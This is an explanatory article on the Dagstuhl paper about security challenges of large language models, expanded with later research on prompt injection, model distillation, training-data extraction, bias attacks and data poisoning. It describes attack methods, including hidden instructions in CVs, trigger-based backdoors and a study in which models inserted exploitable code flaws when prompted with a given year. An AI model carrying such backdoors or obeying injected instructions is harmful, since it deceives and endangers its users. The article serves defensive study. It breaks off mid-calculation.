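# The Dagstuhl paper "Emerging Security Challenges of Large Language Models" (2024)

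## What is the paper, and how does it say language models differ from earlier machine learning?

*Emerging Security Challenges of Large Language Models* (2024) is a short paper on how attackers can manipulate large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and on what researchers still need to know to defend them. Its authors are Hervé Debar of Télécom SudParis, Sven Dietrich of the City University of New York, Pavel Laskov of the University of Liechtenstein, Emil Lupu of Imperial College London and Eirini Ntoutsi of the Universität der Bundeswehr München. They argue from the published literature and a week of discussion, without running experiments, and end with a list of open questions.

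The discussion took place from 22 to 27 October 2023 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre that hosts week-long computer science seminars. Seminar 23431 covered AI in network attack and defence, and its participants split into four working groups: attacks that use AI, the security of language models, trust in AI and threats against it, and AI-powered network defence. The five authors formed the working group on language models. Their text first appeared in the seminar's report, *Network Attack Detection and Defense*, by Dietrich, Kargl and colleagues. The group released a revised version as a separate paper on 23 December 2024.

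The revision added retrieval, which means giving a model documents from outside sources while it answers. It also added that risk is hard to assess because language models are "task-agnostic", so nobody can foresee every use that needs protecting. In the first version, the group knew of no security analysis of the transformer, the neural-network design on which language models are built. By 2024 it cited some studies but called comprehensive ones scarce. The open questions and conclusions hardly changed, so they date from late 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old.

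The paper is about attacks on language models themselves, with ChatGPT as the example throughout. The working group left out the use of language models to write malware, reasoning that a model mostly speeds up that work, as it does for honest programmers.

### How developers build a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. In pre-training, developers run a neural network over a very large collection of text, mostly from the public web, and adjust its parameters to make the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) as small as possible. This sum is large when the network gives low probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. The result is a general text predictor that is not trained for a specific task.

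Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset. A bank might use its own financial documents, while a chatbot company might use examples of helpful and inoffensive answers. Developers also train models on human feedback. People rate or rank a model's answers, and developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then use reinforcement learning to shift the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

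After training, users steer the model through the prompt, which contains a request and any accompanying material. With retrieval, software adds documents from a search engine or database to the prompt. The model then generates its answer one token at a time, using the tokens it has already written as part of the input for the next one.

### How researchers classify attacks

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on learning systems and of defences against them. Researchers classify attacks by whether they happen during training or use, by what the attacker knows about the system and can control, and by the attacker's goal, such as forcing an error or extracting private data. The attacker's knowledge is called "white-box" if they have full access to the model's internals and "black-box" if they can only send inputs and see outputs.

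The classical example is a photograph of a road sign, altered so slightly that a person sees the same sign but the classifier labels it as something else. Mathematically, given an image x with correct label y, the attacker looks for a change δ that maximises the model's error on y while moving no pixel by more than, say, 8/255 of its range. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) credits Szegedy and colleagues with discovering this weakness in deep neural networks in 2014, and describes it as still largely unsolved a decade later.

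### Four differences, and how new they are

The working group's first reason for treating language models separately was that they need so much training text that developers take it from the open web. An attacker can therefore read much of what a future model will learn from, and can also publish pages that end up in the training data. This makes it possible to poison the data, meaning to plant chosen material in it, without a break-in. The group expected planted text to be too small a share of the whole to damage a model overall. It thought narrow subjects were more exposed, because a few planted examples have more influence when there are few others. It gave no figure for how much text an attacker would need.

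Poisoning is older than language models. Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Laskov demonstrated it in a 2012 paper on support vector machines, a classical method that learns a boundary between two classes. Dietrich and colleagues published a keynote in which Laskov counts that paper among the pioneering work on AI security. Attackers could also already influence the training data of spam filters, which learn from mail that spammers send. Training on web data increases the scale and gives attackers a much wider choice of subjects to poison.

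Some of these differences also make attacks harder. In *Position*, a critique of the whole field, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that a language model goes through several rounds of training and that later rounds can overwrite what someone planted earlier. They add that poisoning is difficult to study because a proper test compares a poisoned model with a clean one trained from scratch, and a single training run of a leading model can cost millions of dollars.

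The working group's second difference is that most organisations cannot afford pre-training, so they adapt a model that somebody else made and that others may have fine-tuned in between. The adapted model can retain anything an attacker planted earlier. The buyer often cannot find out where the model originated, who fine-tuned it or on which data. Builders of image classifiers also commonly started from networks that others had trained, but customers can now inspect less. Many of the most influential models are closed, and Rando and colleagues note that their owners update them without announcing it, so outside researchers may not know which version they are testing.

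*Chasing Shadows* (2025), an independent review of 72 research papers on language models and security, largely agrees with the Dagstuhl paper. It describes new risks throughout the workflow: poisoning through web scraping, accidental data leaks in pre-training, reliance on synthetic text in fine-tuning, and sensitivity to context in prompts. It also includes evaluation, where results are unstable because researchers access the model through an online service that changes. The Dagstuhl working group discusses that stage only briefly.

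The paper's strongest example of a difference is the prompt. Training fixes an image classifier's task, and the input is just the picture to classify. A language model's prompt contains both the task and the material to work on, so anyone who writes part of it can try to change the task. This may be a user trying to get round limits set in fine-tuning, someone positioned between the user and the model, or someone who controls a document that the user supplies. Any of them could also activate a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. An innocent user could do so by accident if the trigger is something natural, like a sentiment or an unusual turn of phrase.

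Classical attacks also worked through the input, but they changed the answer to a fixed question. The changes to the input had to be small. If a picture of a cat is altered so much that it no longer shows a cat, the classifier is right to change its answer. Rando and colleagues find no such limit for text. If a model should never give instructions for building explosives, any prompt that elicits them counts as an attack.

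The last difference is in the output. A classifier picks one label from a list, whereas a language model writes free text. A classifier that tells cats from dogs cannot tell cars from airplanes, but people expect a language model to be useful on any question they can phrase, according to *Security and Privacy of Large Language Models* by Günnemann, Laskov and colleagues. That paper is the report of a follow-up seminar that Laskov and Lupu co-organised in November 2025. Language models also hallucinate, producing false or unsupported statements with no attacker involved, so a wrong answer is poor evidence of an attack.

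Open-ended output makes success hard to define for both attackers and defenders. Researchers often ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and Rando and colleagues describe several problems with this. Many such judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A defence built on a filter similar to the judge can score almost perfectly and still fail wherever the judge fails. Rando and colleagues also note that the earlier problem of altered images remains open after ten years, even though it had a clear goal, limits on the attacker and a simple score. That precision mainly allowed researchers to see that their defences had failed. Rando and colleagues also report a more hopeful view, that the field looks worse off only because it has moved from toy problems to real ones.

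At the 2025 seminar, Giovanni Cherubin of Microsoft Research named another difference, which the working group had not raised. In the abstract that Günnemann and colleagues print, he argues that security research on classical models could draw on a deep theory of learning, developed in the second half of the twentieth century by Vladimir Vapnik, Leslie Valiant and others. That theory supported successes such as privacy-preserving machine learning, as well as proofs that adversarial examples are unavoidable in some domains. Cherubin sees no comparable theory of models that generate text token by token, and expects none in the foreseeable future. This helps explain why defenders of language models work so much by trial and error. Even with a theory, they might not find a defence, since some of the classical results were negative.

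### The argument from complexity

In their conclusion, Debar and colleagues connect these differences through "economy of mechanism", a principle they name without explaining. The principle, from Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's classic 1975 paper on protecting information in computers, is to keep a design as small and simple as possible. Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that people don't notice flaws that let intruders in during normal use, so someone has to inspect the design piece by piece, which is feasible only if the design is small.

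Language models break this rule at every level the working group considered: architecture, training data and process, supply chain, deployment and prompts. The group worries that much of the complexity cannot be removed, because it makes the models useful. The group describes three trade-offs that may be "difficult or even impossible".

The paper argues that a language model's supply chain is very hard to secure because the model draws on so many sources of data, earlier models and feedback. This is true, but it is the least specific of the paper's points, because ordinary software with hundreds of borrowed components has the same problem.

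The paper also describes a tension between versatility and protection against backdoors. Developers want a model that can do many tasks and recognise from the input which one to perform. A backdoor is likewise a behaviour triggered by a certain input, and the paper says it may be "just yet another task". If so, a backdoor differs from a skill only in who wanted it, not in any formal property. Rando and colleagues offer a partial answer, observing that attackers often want behaviour that developers explicitly train against, such as producing harmful content. That helps less when the hidden behaviour looks harmless out of context.

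The remaining trade-off is that users want a model to work out what request a text contains, but a model that does so can also follow instructions that an attacker has hidden there. Security researchers call this prompt injection. More evidence has since accumulated on this trade-off than on either of the other two.

### Prompt injection in 2026

Security failures can do more harm now that some language models work as agents, which can act through tools such as a browser, files or a mail account. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Ariel Fogel, a researcher with the software-security organisation OWASP, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem".

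Developers now publish failure rates, and some are low. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that about 0.05% of direct attacks through the chat succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, as did, on average, 3.77% of indirect attacks, which arrive in outside content. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that the later GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct and 97.13% of indirect attacks. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan.

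Such figures depend heavily on who attacks and how often. The direct attacks on GPT-5.6 came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI had also used to generate training material for the model, so the 0.05% is weak evidence about attackers who use other methods. Results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat took from the model's system card of February 2026, show how much the setting and the number of attempts matter. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 200 attempts raised the chance of at least one success to 78.6%. With safeguards, the chance after 200 attempts was 57.1%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 25 attempts, so the model evidently resists repeated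 attacks in some scenarios.

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks prompt injection is an inherent weakness of language models. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* compares it with an old attack on databases in which text typed into a web form runs as a command. Programmers solved that problem by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from all the text before it. David C calls it "inherently confusable" and expects that design can make attacks less likely and less damaging but can't rule them out.

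Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn this intuition into a theorem. Suppose an observer sees one of the vectors that a model computes internally, and has to guess whether it came from the developer's trusted instructions or from untrusted text. If both are equally likely, the best possible guesser errs with probability

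P = ½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of vectors and 1 if the distributions never overlap. Only complete separation brings the error to zero. At the model's entrance separation is impossible, since a word has the same vector whoever wrote it. In deeper layers, where vectors also reflect position and context, the three authors assume an overlap without proving it, and the result is only as strong as that assumption. The theorem also rules out a guarantee, which is compatible with a very small failure rate. And it does not cover systems in which something outside the model decides which actions go ahead.

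The more confident camp builds on that exception. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, is just as pessimistic about the model. It conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences inside the model, and proposes treating the model the way an operating system treats an unknown program. A separate component, the reference monitor, checks every file access, command and network message against a policy before it happens. An injected instruction may still lead the model to request a forbidden action, but the monitor blocks the request. The system's security depends on the monitor, the policy and a few other parts, which the paper proposes to keep small. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle to everything around the model. It also eases the working group's trade-off, because the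 model can go on interpreting whatever text it meets, provided that something much simpler controls what it may do.

David C recommends the same kind of safeguards, so the two camps differ mainly over how much risk remains afterwards. That risk may be considerable. Users state their wishes in ordinary language and revise them as they go, and the systems proposal treats reliably translating those wishes into a formal policy as an open research problem. A monitor also governs only actions. If a recruiter uses a model to rank applicants, and one CV contains a hidden instruction to rank its author first, the model can obey without taking any forbidden action. David C suggests that a language model may not be a good choice for a system that cannot tolerate that sort of remaining risk.

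## What would an attacker want from a language model?

Debar and colleagues list six objectives that an attacker might have. These are examples from their discussion, not a complete list. One is falsified output, as when a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV to get one false answer from the model. Security engineers usually sort attacks by the property they damage: confidentiality (only the right people can read something), integrity (nobody has tampered with it) or availability (it works when its users need it). The paper does not sort its objectives this way, but each fits one or two of these properties.

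### Stealing the model

Stealing a model violates its confidentiality. The working group expected cost to be the motive, since an attacker who lacks the hardware and data to train a model may prefer to take a finished one. The group worried most about thieves who then alter the model for other attacks.

An attacker could break in and copy a model's parameters, but most of the public evidence concerns distillation, which needs no break-in. The attacker sends many questions to one model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, on the answers. This training minimises the same sum of negative log-probabilities as pre-training, except that the teacher wrote the tokens to be predicted. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, notes that adversarial distillation often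 breaches the developer's terms of use, and that the result depends partly on how many answers the attacker obtains and how much computing power it has. The attacker gets an imitation of the model's behaviour and still has to pay for training.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of copying its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counts over 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 13 million by MiniMax. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and others had it grade answers, so that it served as the reward model for reinforcement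 learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further in a joint advisory that names six Chinese companies and calls distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 only that August. Perhaps the agencies mean later versions of V3.

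Nearly all this evidence comes from the companies that were copied and from their government. Anthropic also uses its account to argue for export controls on chips, a policy it already supported. It describes its attributions as high-confidence and bases them on network addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. OpenAI shared less when it linked part of a later campaign to Moonshot, and Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that it offered no hard evidence. It seems well established that copying happens on a large scale, but much less clear how much of any Chinese model's ability comes from it.

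The contest has since moved to the reasoning that models write before they answer, which developers mostly hide or summarise. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports Anthropic's measurement of how much this text helps a copier. A student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Hiding the exact reasoning therefore lowers the student's score by 8.6 points, but summaries are still enough to train a capable one.

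OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt, first seen in July 2026, to extract such reasoning. The operators manipulated exchanges with the model until it reproduced the protected text, without breaking encryption or entering a database. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, describes the company's countermeasures. According to O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026), extraction succeeded in 54.0% of OpenAI's internal tests against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's software now discards protected reasoning if a customer edits an earlier message, and it checks for leaked reasoning in the commands a model sends to outside tools.

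Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the company's new methods cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. A company can only count the harvesting it notices, so the true reduction may be smaller. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up revenue on trillions of tokens to defend against distillers, who are paying customers. O’Shei objects that honest customers lose the model's reasoning too, which often gives the first sign that an automated process is going wrong.

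### Denial of service

A denial-of-service attack targets a model's availability by keeping it from answering in time. The working group thought flooding a chatbot's web page with requests would differ little from older attacks on websites. It also imagined a more advanced attack in which particular inputs make the model itself fail.

Models that reason at length are vulnerable to a similar attack, because the input affects how much they write before answering. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) placed decoy puzzles in public text that an application would retrieve. The model worked through the puzzle and then answered the user's question, usually correctly. The attack multiplied the number of reasoning tokens by up to 18 on one set of questions and by up to 46 on another. The researchers tested OpenAI's o1, o1-mini and o3-mini and the open model DeepSeek R1, all of which are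 now old.

In this attack, the user still gets a good answer, but late, and the operator pays for the extra computation. The attack is therefore harder to notice than a crash. Capping the length of the model's reasoning limits the damage, though a strict cap also cuts short the long reasoning that some legitimate questions need.

### Disclosure of private data

The third attacker objective in the paper, also an attack on confidentiality, is to make a model reveal sensitive material from its training data. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) that this worked on ChatGPT. They asked it to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. It eventually stopped repeating the word and produced other text, some of it from its training data, including real people's contact details. They collected more than 10,000 distinct passages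 of training text for about $200.

Later models still memorize long texts. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial models the opening words of a book, repeatedly asked for more, and measured how much of the book the models reproduced in long, nearly exact stretches. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%, both without any trick to get past a refusal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8%, but only with such a trick. GPT-4.1 reproduced 4.0%.

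A famous novel is an easy case because models memorise repeated text best, and copies and quotations of the novel appear all over the web, while a private address may appear only once. The book results therefore show that training text can remain in a finished commercial product, but they give little indication of how often an attacker could find a particular person's secrets. Researchers can also check a novel against the printed copy, whereas an attacker has trouble telling a memorised address from an invented one.

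### Systematic bias

The working group uses "systematic bias" to mean making a model give slanted answers to all questions, which is an attack on integrity. Lujo Bauer of Carnegie Mellon University presented the best experiment on planted bias, which tests a narrower attack, at the follow-up seminar in 2025 (report edited by Günnemann and colleagues). The attacker runs a service that offers people improved prompts and replaces a few words with synonyms. These changes made a model up to 78% more likely to mention a chosen brand, politician or country.

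*LLM Whisperer* (2024) describes the attack and a test with people. Small differences in wording can change what a model recommends, so the attacker looks for synonyms that push the answer in the desired direction. Participants imagined they were shopping and asked the model to recommend brands, half with altered prompts and half with the originals. The researchers tested whether people could tell the two versions of a prompt apart, noticed a difference in the answers, and were influenced by the extra mentions of the promoted brand. People did not spot the manipulation, and they paid more attention to that brand.

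The 78% is the largest effect, and people who notice a brand may not buy it. The attack also works on one prompt at a time and leaves the model unchanged, so it does not produce the bias across all questions that the working group described. But it may be closer to what a real attacker would pay for. A company that wants to sell more shoes gains nothing from biased answers about medieval history, and a model biased on everything would be easier to catch.

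### Gradual degradation

The working group also imagined an attacker who gradually makes a model's answers worse through long use and feedback. This damages the model's integrity first and, if the decline goes far enough, its availability.

The nearest well-known result involves no attacker. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained each generation of a small language model on text from the one before. Rare material disappeared first, and after several generations the output was nonsense. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers do not normally throw away their old data. For a simple case, linear regression, they worked out the expected error after n generations. If each generation's data replaces the last, the error is

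E × n,

where E is the error of the first model, so it grows without limit. If new data joins the old, generation i has only a 1/i share of the whole, and the error stays below

E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = E × π²/6,

or about 1.64 times the original. Their experiments with language models showed the same pattern. The danger thus depends on whether developers keep their original data, which an outsider does not control. Developers can also compare each new version with its predecessor and withdraw it if it is worse. For an attacker this makes slow, general damage an unpromising plan.

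Defenders may have more use than attackers for what the working group describes as degrading someone else's model. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies that suspect distillation to alter their models' answers subtly, so that the copier gains less from training on them.

### Falsified output

The last objective is to make a model give the attacker's chosen answer to specific queries, which is also an attack on integrity. One cheap method is to publish false claims where chatbots will find them. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots on false stories spread by Pravda, a network of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. The chatbots repeated the stories in about a third of their answers.

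Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less disinformation than NewsGuard did. In their tests, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, mostly on subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered. Part of the difference is probably because some of NewsGuard's questions were leading or deliberately asked for propaganda. These results still support the Dagstuhl group's guess that narrow subjects are the most exposed, although here the false text mostly reaches the model through web search and need not enter its training data.

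Debar and colleagues wrote that completely controlling a model's output through an attack "has yet to be demonstrated". Whether that is still true depends on what complete control means. Attackers could already control a model's answer to an input they chose. Li and Fung (2025), in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, credit Wallace and colleagues with using rare sequences of tokens to make GPT-2, a 2019 model, produce text of the attacker's choosing. They also describe *BackdoorLLM*, a comparison of eight kinds of backdoor attack on open models, in which small sets of planted examples were enough for the attacks to work.

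None of these attacks gives an attacker control over every answer. Most attackers would not want it, since a backdoor stays hidden only while the model behaves normally the rest of the time. Someone who has the model's parameters can retrain it to say almost anything, as developers do. The working group's sentence holds for outsiders who want total control, but it is a poor guide to the risk, because an outsider can do a lot of harm with one false answer to the right question.

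### Thompson's compiler

The paper illustrates the possible impact with program code. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a machine can run. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that recognised Unix's login program and inserted a secret password into it. The compiler also recognised its own source code and reinserted both tricks whenever anyone built a new compiler. Thompson could then delete every trace of the tricks from the compiler's source code, and reading it would not reveal the flaw.

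The working group suggests that a language model could likewise write flawed programs for everyone who uses it, and could vary the flaws, whereas Thompson's compiler always inserted the same one. Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that a compromised model could do this. They trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Li and Fung stress that such hidden behaviour survived later safety training.

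A more recent test found a similar pattern in a released product. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities in 19% of ordinary cases. The share rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, although the location was irrelevant to the programming task. CrowdStrike suggested that this might be a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's line on sensitive subjects, and did not conclude that anyone had planted the behavior.

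Thompson's compiler is more frightening than a language model in one respect, because it left no sign of the attack in the source code. A language model usually produces source code that a programmer or a scanning tool can inspect. But given the 19% figure, a reviewer who finds a planted flaw has no reason to suspect anything worse than an ordinary mistake.

### What the list leaves out

The working group excludes ordinary software bugs, since programs that run language models have the same flaws as other programs. This keeps the list focused, but software bugs are hard to separate from flaws in the model in practice. For example, the people who extracted OpenAI's hidden reasoning manipulated the model, but part of OpenAI's fix was to change how its software handles edited messages. Perhaps a list of attackers' objectives should not depend on where the flaw lies, because the objective is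 the same in both cases.

Bias and falsified output also overlap. The paper separates them by whether the attack affects all questions or specific ones, but it also mentions "biased outputs" under falsification. Bauer's attack fits both entries because it targets a specific brand but only shifts probabilities, and no single answer need be false. A single objective with a scale from narrow to broad would have been clearer.

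The paper has no entry for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to give forbidden help, although it discusses how users evade safety training. Li and Fung put jailbreaking and prompt injection in the first of their four categories of threat.

The list's most serious omission from today's point of view is making an agent take harmful actions. The list dates from 2023, when ChatGPT mostly produced text for a person to read, and every objective on it concerns the model or its answers. An attacker who hijacks an agent may care about neither. Li and Fung describe Morris-II, an experimental worm that spread between e-mail assistants through instructions hidden in messages and stole data. The Dagstuhl paper's privacy objective would not cover that theft, because the objective concerns training data and the worm took data from the user's mail.

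In the February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, some injected instructions got through even with safeguards. When an agent has access to a mailbox or a bank account, an attacker can use such instructions to harm its user without changing the model's parameters, training data or general accuracy.

| Objective | Property attacked | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing the model | Confidentiality | Companies report copying of behaviour through millions of queries; its contribution to rival models is uncertain |
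| Denial of service | Availability | Experiments multiplied reasoning length up to 46 times on older models |
| Disclosure of private data | Confidentiality | Researchers extracted nearly whole books from commercial models; the risk for rare personal data is less clear |
| Systematic bias | Integrity | Altered prompts shift mentions of chosen concepts; these experiments do not show bias across all questions |
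| Gradual degradation | Integrity, then availability | Models can collapse when generated text replaces original data; keeping the original data largely prevents it |
| Falsified output | Integrity | Attackers can control answers to chosen inputs; total control by an outsider remains undemonstrated |
| Hijacking an agent (not in the paper) | Integrity, often confidentiality | Tests in 2026 still succeeded against a leading model, at rates that depended heavily on the setting |

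## Where can an attacker enter the supply chain, and how much poisoned data does it take?

Debar and colleagues diagram a language model's supply chain as data flowing into and out of the model. Training data, fine-tuning data and human feedback shape the model before release. Users then send prompts and receive answers, and the developer may keep their conversations and ratings for later training. Retrieval adds documents from outside sources. Debar and colleagues also consider what people make from the output.

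| Part of the supply chain | Who can influence it | Attack class in the paper | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone who publishes on the web | Data poisoning | Permanent |
| Fine-tuning data | Suppliers and contractors | Data poisoning | Permanent |
| Human feedback | People hired to rate answers | Feedback poisoning | Permanent |
| User feedback | Any user | Feedback poisoning | Permanent if the developer trains on it |
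| Prompt | The user, or anyone who supplies part of the text | Prompting attack | Passing, unless the prompt becomes training data |
| Outside sources | Whoever writes the documents | None given | Passing |
| The model itself | Its makers and redistributors | Algorithm poisoning | Permanent |
| Products made from the output | Whoever handles the answers | Attacks on derivative products | None |

The paper says little about some of these classes. Under algorithm poisoning, it lists parts of the transformer design and notes that research on their weaknesses is recent, but describes no attack. For derivative products, it mentions rewording an answer after the model has written it, and SVEN, a method that steers a model towards writing either secure or risky code. The diagram includes outside sources, but the paper gives them no attack class, although prompt injection often arrives through them.

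### Permanent and passing effects

The working group divides attacks by whether they change the model. Poisoned training data alters the model's parameters, so everyone who uses the model afterwards gets the altered version. A prompting attack affects one session and does not change the parameters. User feedback can make a prompting attack permanent, because the developer may later train on the conversation. The group cites OpenAI's policy of training on what people type into ChatGPT unless they opt out, and notes that outsiders learn little about which conversations a developer uses.

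This division describes the effect on the model better than it describes the harm. A false document in a company's database doesn't change the model, but it can mislead every employee who asks about the subject until somebody deletes it. A backdoor in the parameters, however, can fade with further training.

The paper's example of a backdoor comes from a 2023 study by Alexander Wan and colleagues that used the name "Joe Biden" as the trigger. When the name appeared in a prompt, the poisoned model might wrongly classify the text's sentiment as positive, or answer with a single character. About 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to make T5, an older language model, associate a chosen phrase with a negative judgement.

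A trigger can be something people type anyway, such as a politician's name or an everyday word. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model write far too much when the prompt contains the word "briefly". Synonyms that never appeared in the poisoned examples, such as "succinctly", also set it off. Accidental triggering helps this attacker, who wants to run up the operator's costs, but it would be a drawback for an attacker who wanted the backdoor to stay hidden.

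### How many documents does a backdoor need?

The working group lists "How much time or poisoned data is needed?" as an open question. It guessed only that targeted damage would be easier than general damage. At the time, researchers usually measured poison as a percentage of the training data. A common figure was 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the percentage of poisoned data is the right measure. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They normally used 20 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models got more text, but they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and trained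 every combination three times. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

They measured success by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, which is high when text is unpredictable. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably broken. With 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, and with 100 documents the attack failed. The largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference to the attack's success.

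A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, and the 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens. The poison was therefore

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens, or 420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016% of the data.

If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the training data, it would have taken 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length. Models of different sizes learned the backdoor at similar stages of training, after training on a similar number of poisoned documents.

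Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to plant a backdoor that switches it from English to German. The pattern also held in fine-tuning. When they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data, which they varied from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

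The number 250 may not apply to a commercial chatbot. Leading models are much larger than 13 billion parameters. Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant, and Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

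### When does the amount grow with the data?

A possible reason why clean text does so little against a backdoor is that it almost never contains the trigger, so it gives the model no evidence against the planted rule. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, work out a simple case exactly. Their model sorts points into two classes, and the attacker shifts a share π of one class by a distance α and gives those points the wrong label. A model with fixed features, which only learns how to weigh them, needs a trigger of strength

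α ∝ π^(−1/2),

while a model that learns its own features, as modern networks do, needs only

α ∝ π^(−1/4).

If the poisoned share falls by a factor of 100, the trigger must be 10 times stronger in the model with fixed features but only about 3.2 times stronger in the model that learns its features. So in this theory, a fixed number of poisoned examples slowly becomes less effective as the clean data grows. Trigger strength has an exact meaning for points in space but no obvious meaning for a phrase in a sentence, so the result explains the trend but cannot predict how many documents an attacker needs. The same limit applies to *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with one poison sample* by Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), which proves that a single example can suffice in linear models and two-layer networks, whereas 100 were too few in the experiments of Souly and colleagues.

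General damage behaves differently. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on data with a growing share ε of corrupted text and measured how much worse they predicted clean text. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed

Δ ≈ C × ε^a.

If the training loss changed smoothly with ε, the exponent a would normally be 2, and halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which Halder and colleagues attribute to rare examples that carry a lot of information. They show in a solvable model how such examples produce fractional exponents.

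C and a both change with model size and training time, so the formula can't be used for reliable forecasts. But it depends on the share of training text that is poisoned, which shrinks when the developer adds clean text. This supports the working group's guess that an attacker would find it hard to damage a model broadly. The group was also right about targeted attacks, but probably overestimated how much poisoned text they need.

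### Can planted text reach the training data?

An attacker who posts something on the web doesn't know whether a crawler will collect it or whether the developer's filters will keep it. Souly and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by putting their documents straight into the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment on a web page reaches the training set. They used pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, rather than posting on real sites. They replaced existing comments with planted ones and ran the pages through the open tools used to build a real training set.

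They found comments on 3.4% of the pages. Of the planted comments, 71.9% were still there after software had extracted the plain text, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters for form, language and quality. Together this gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

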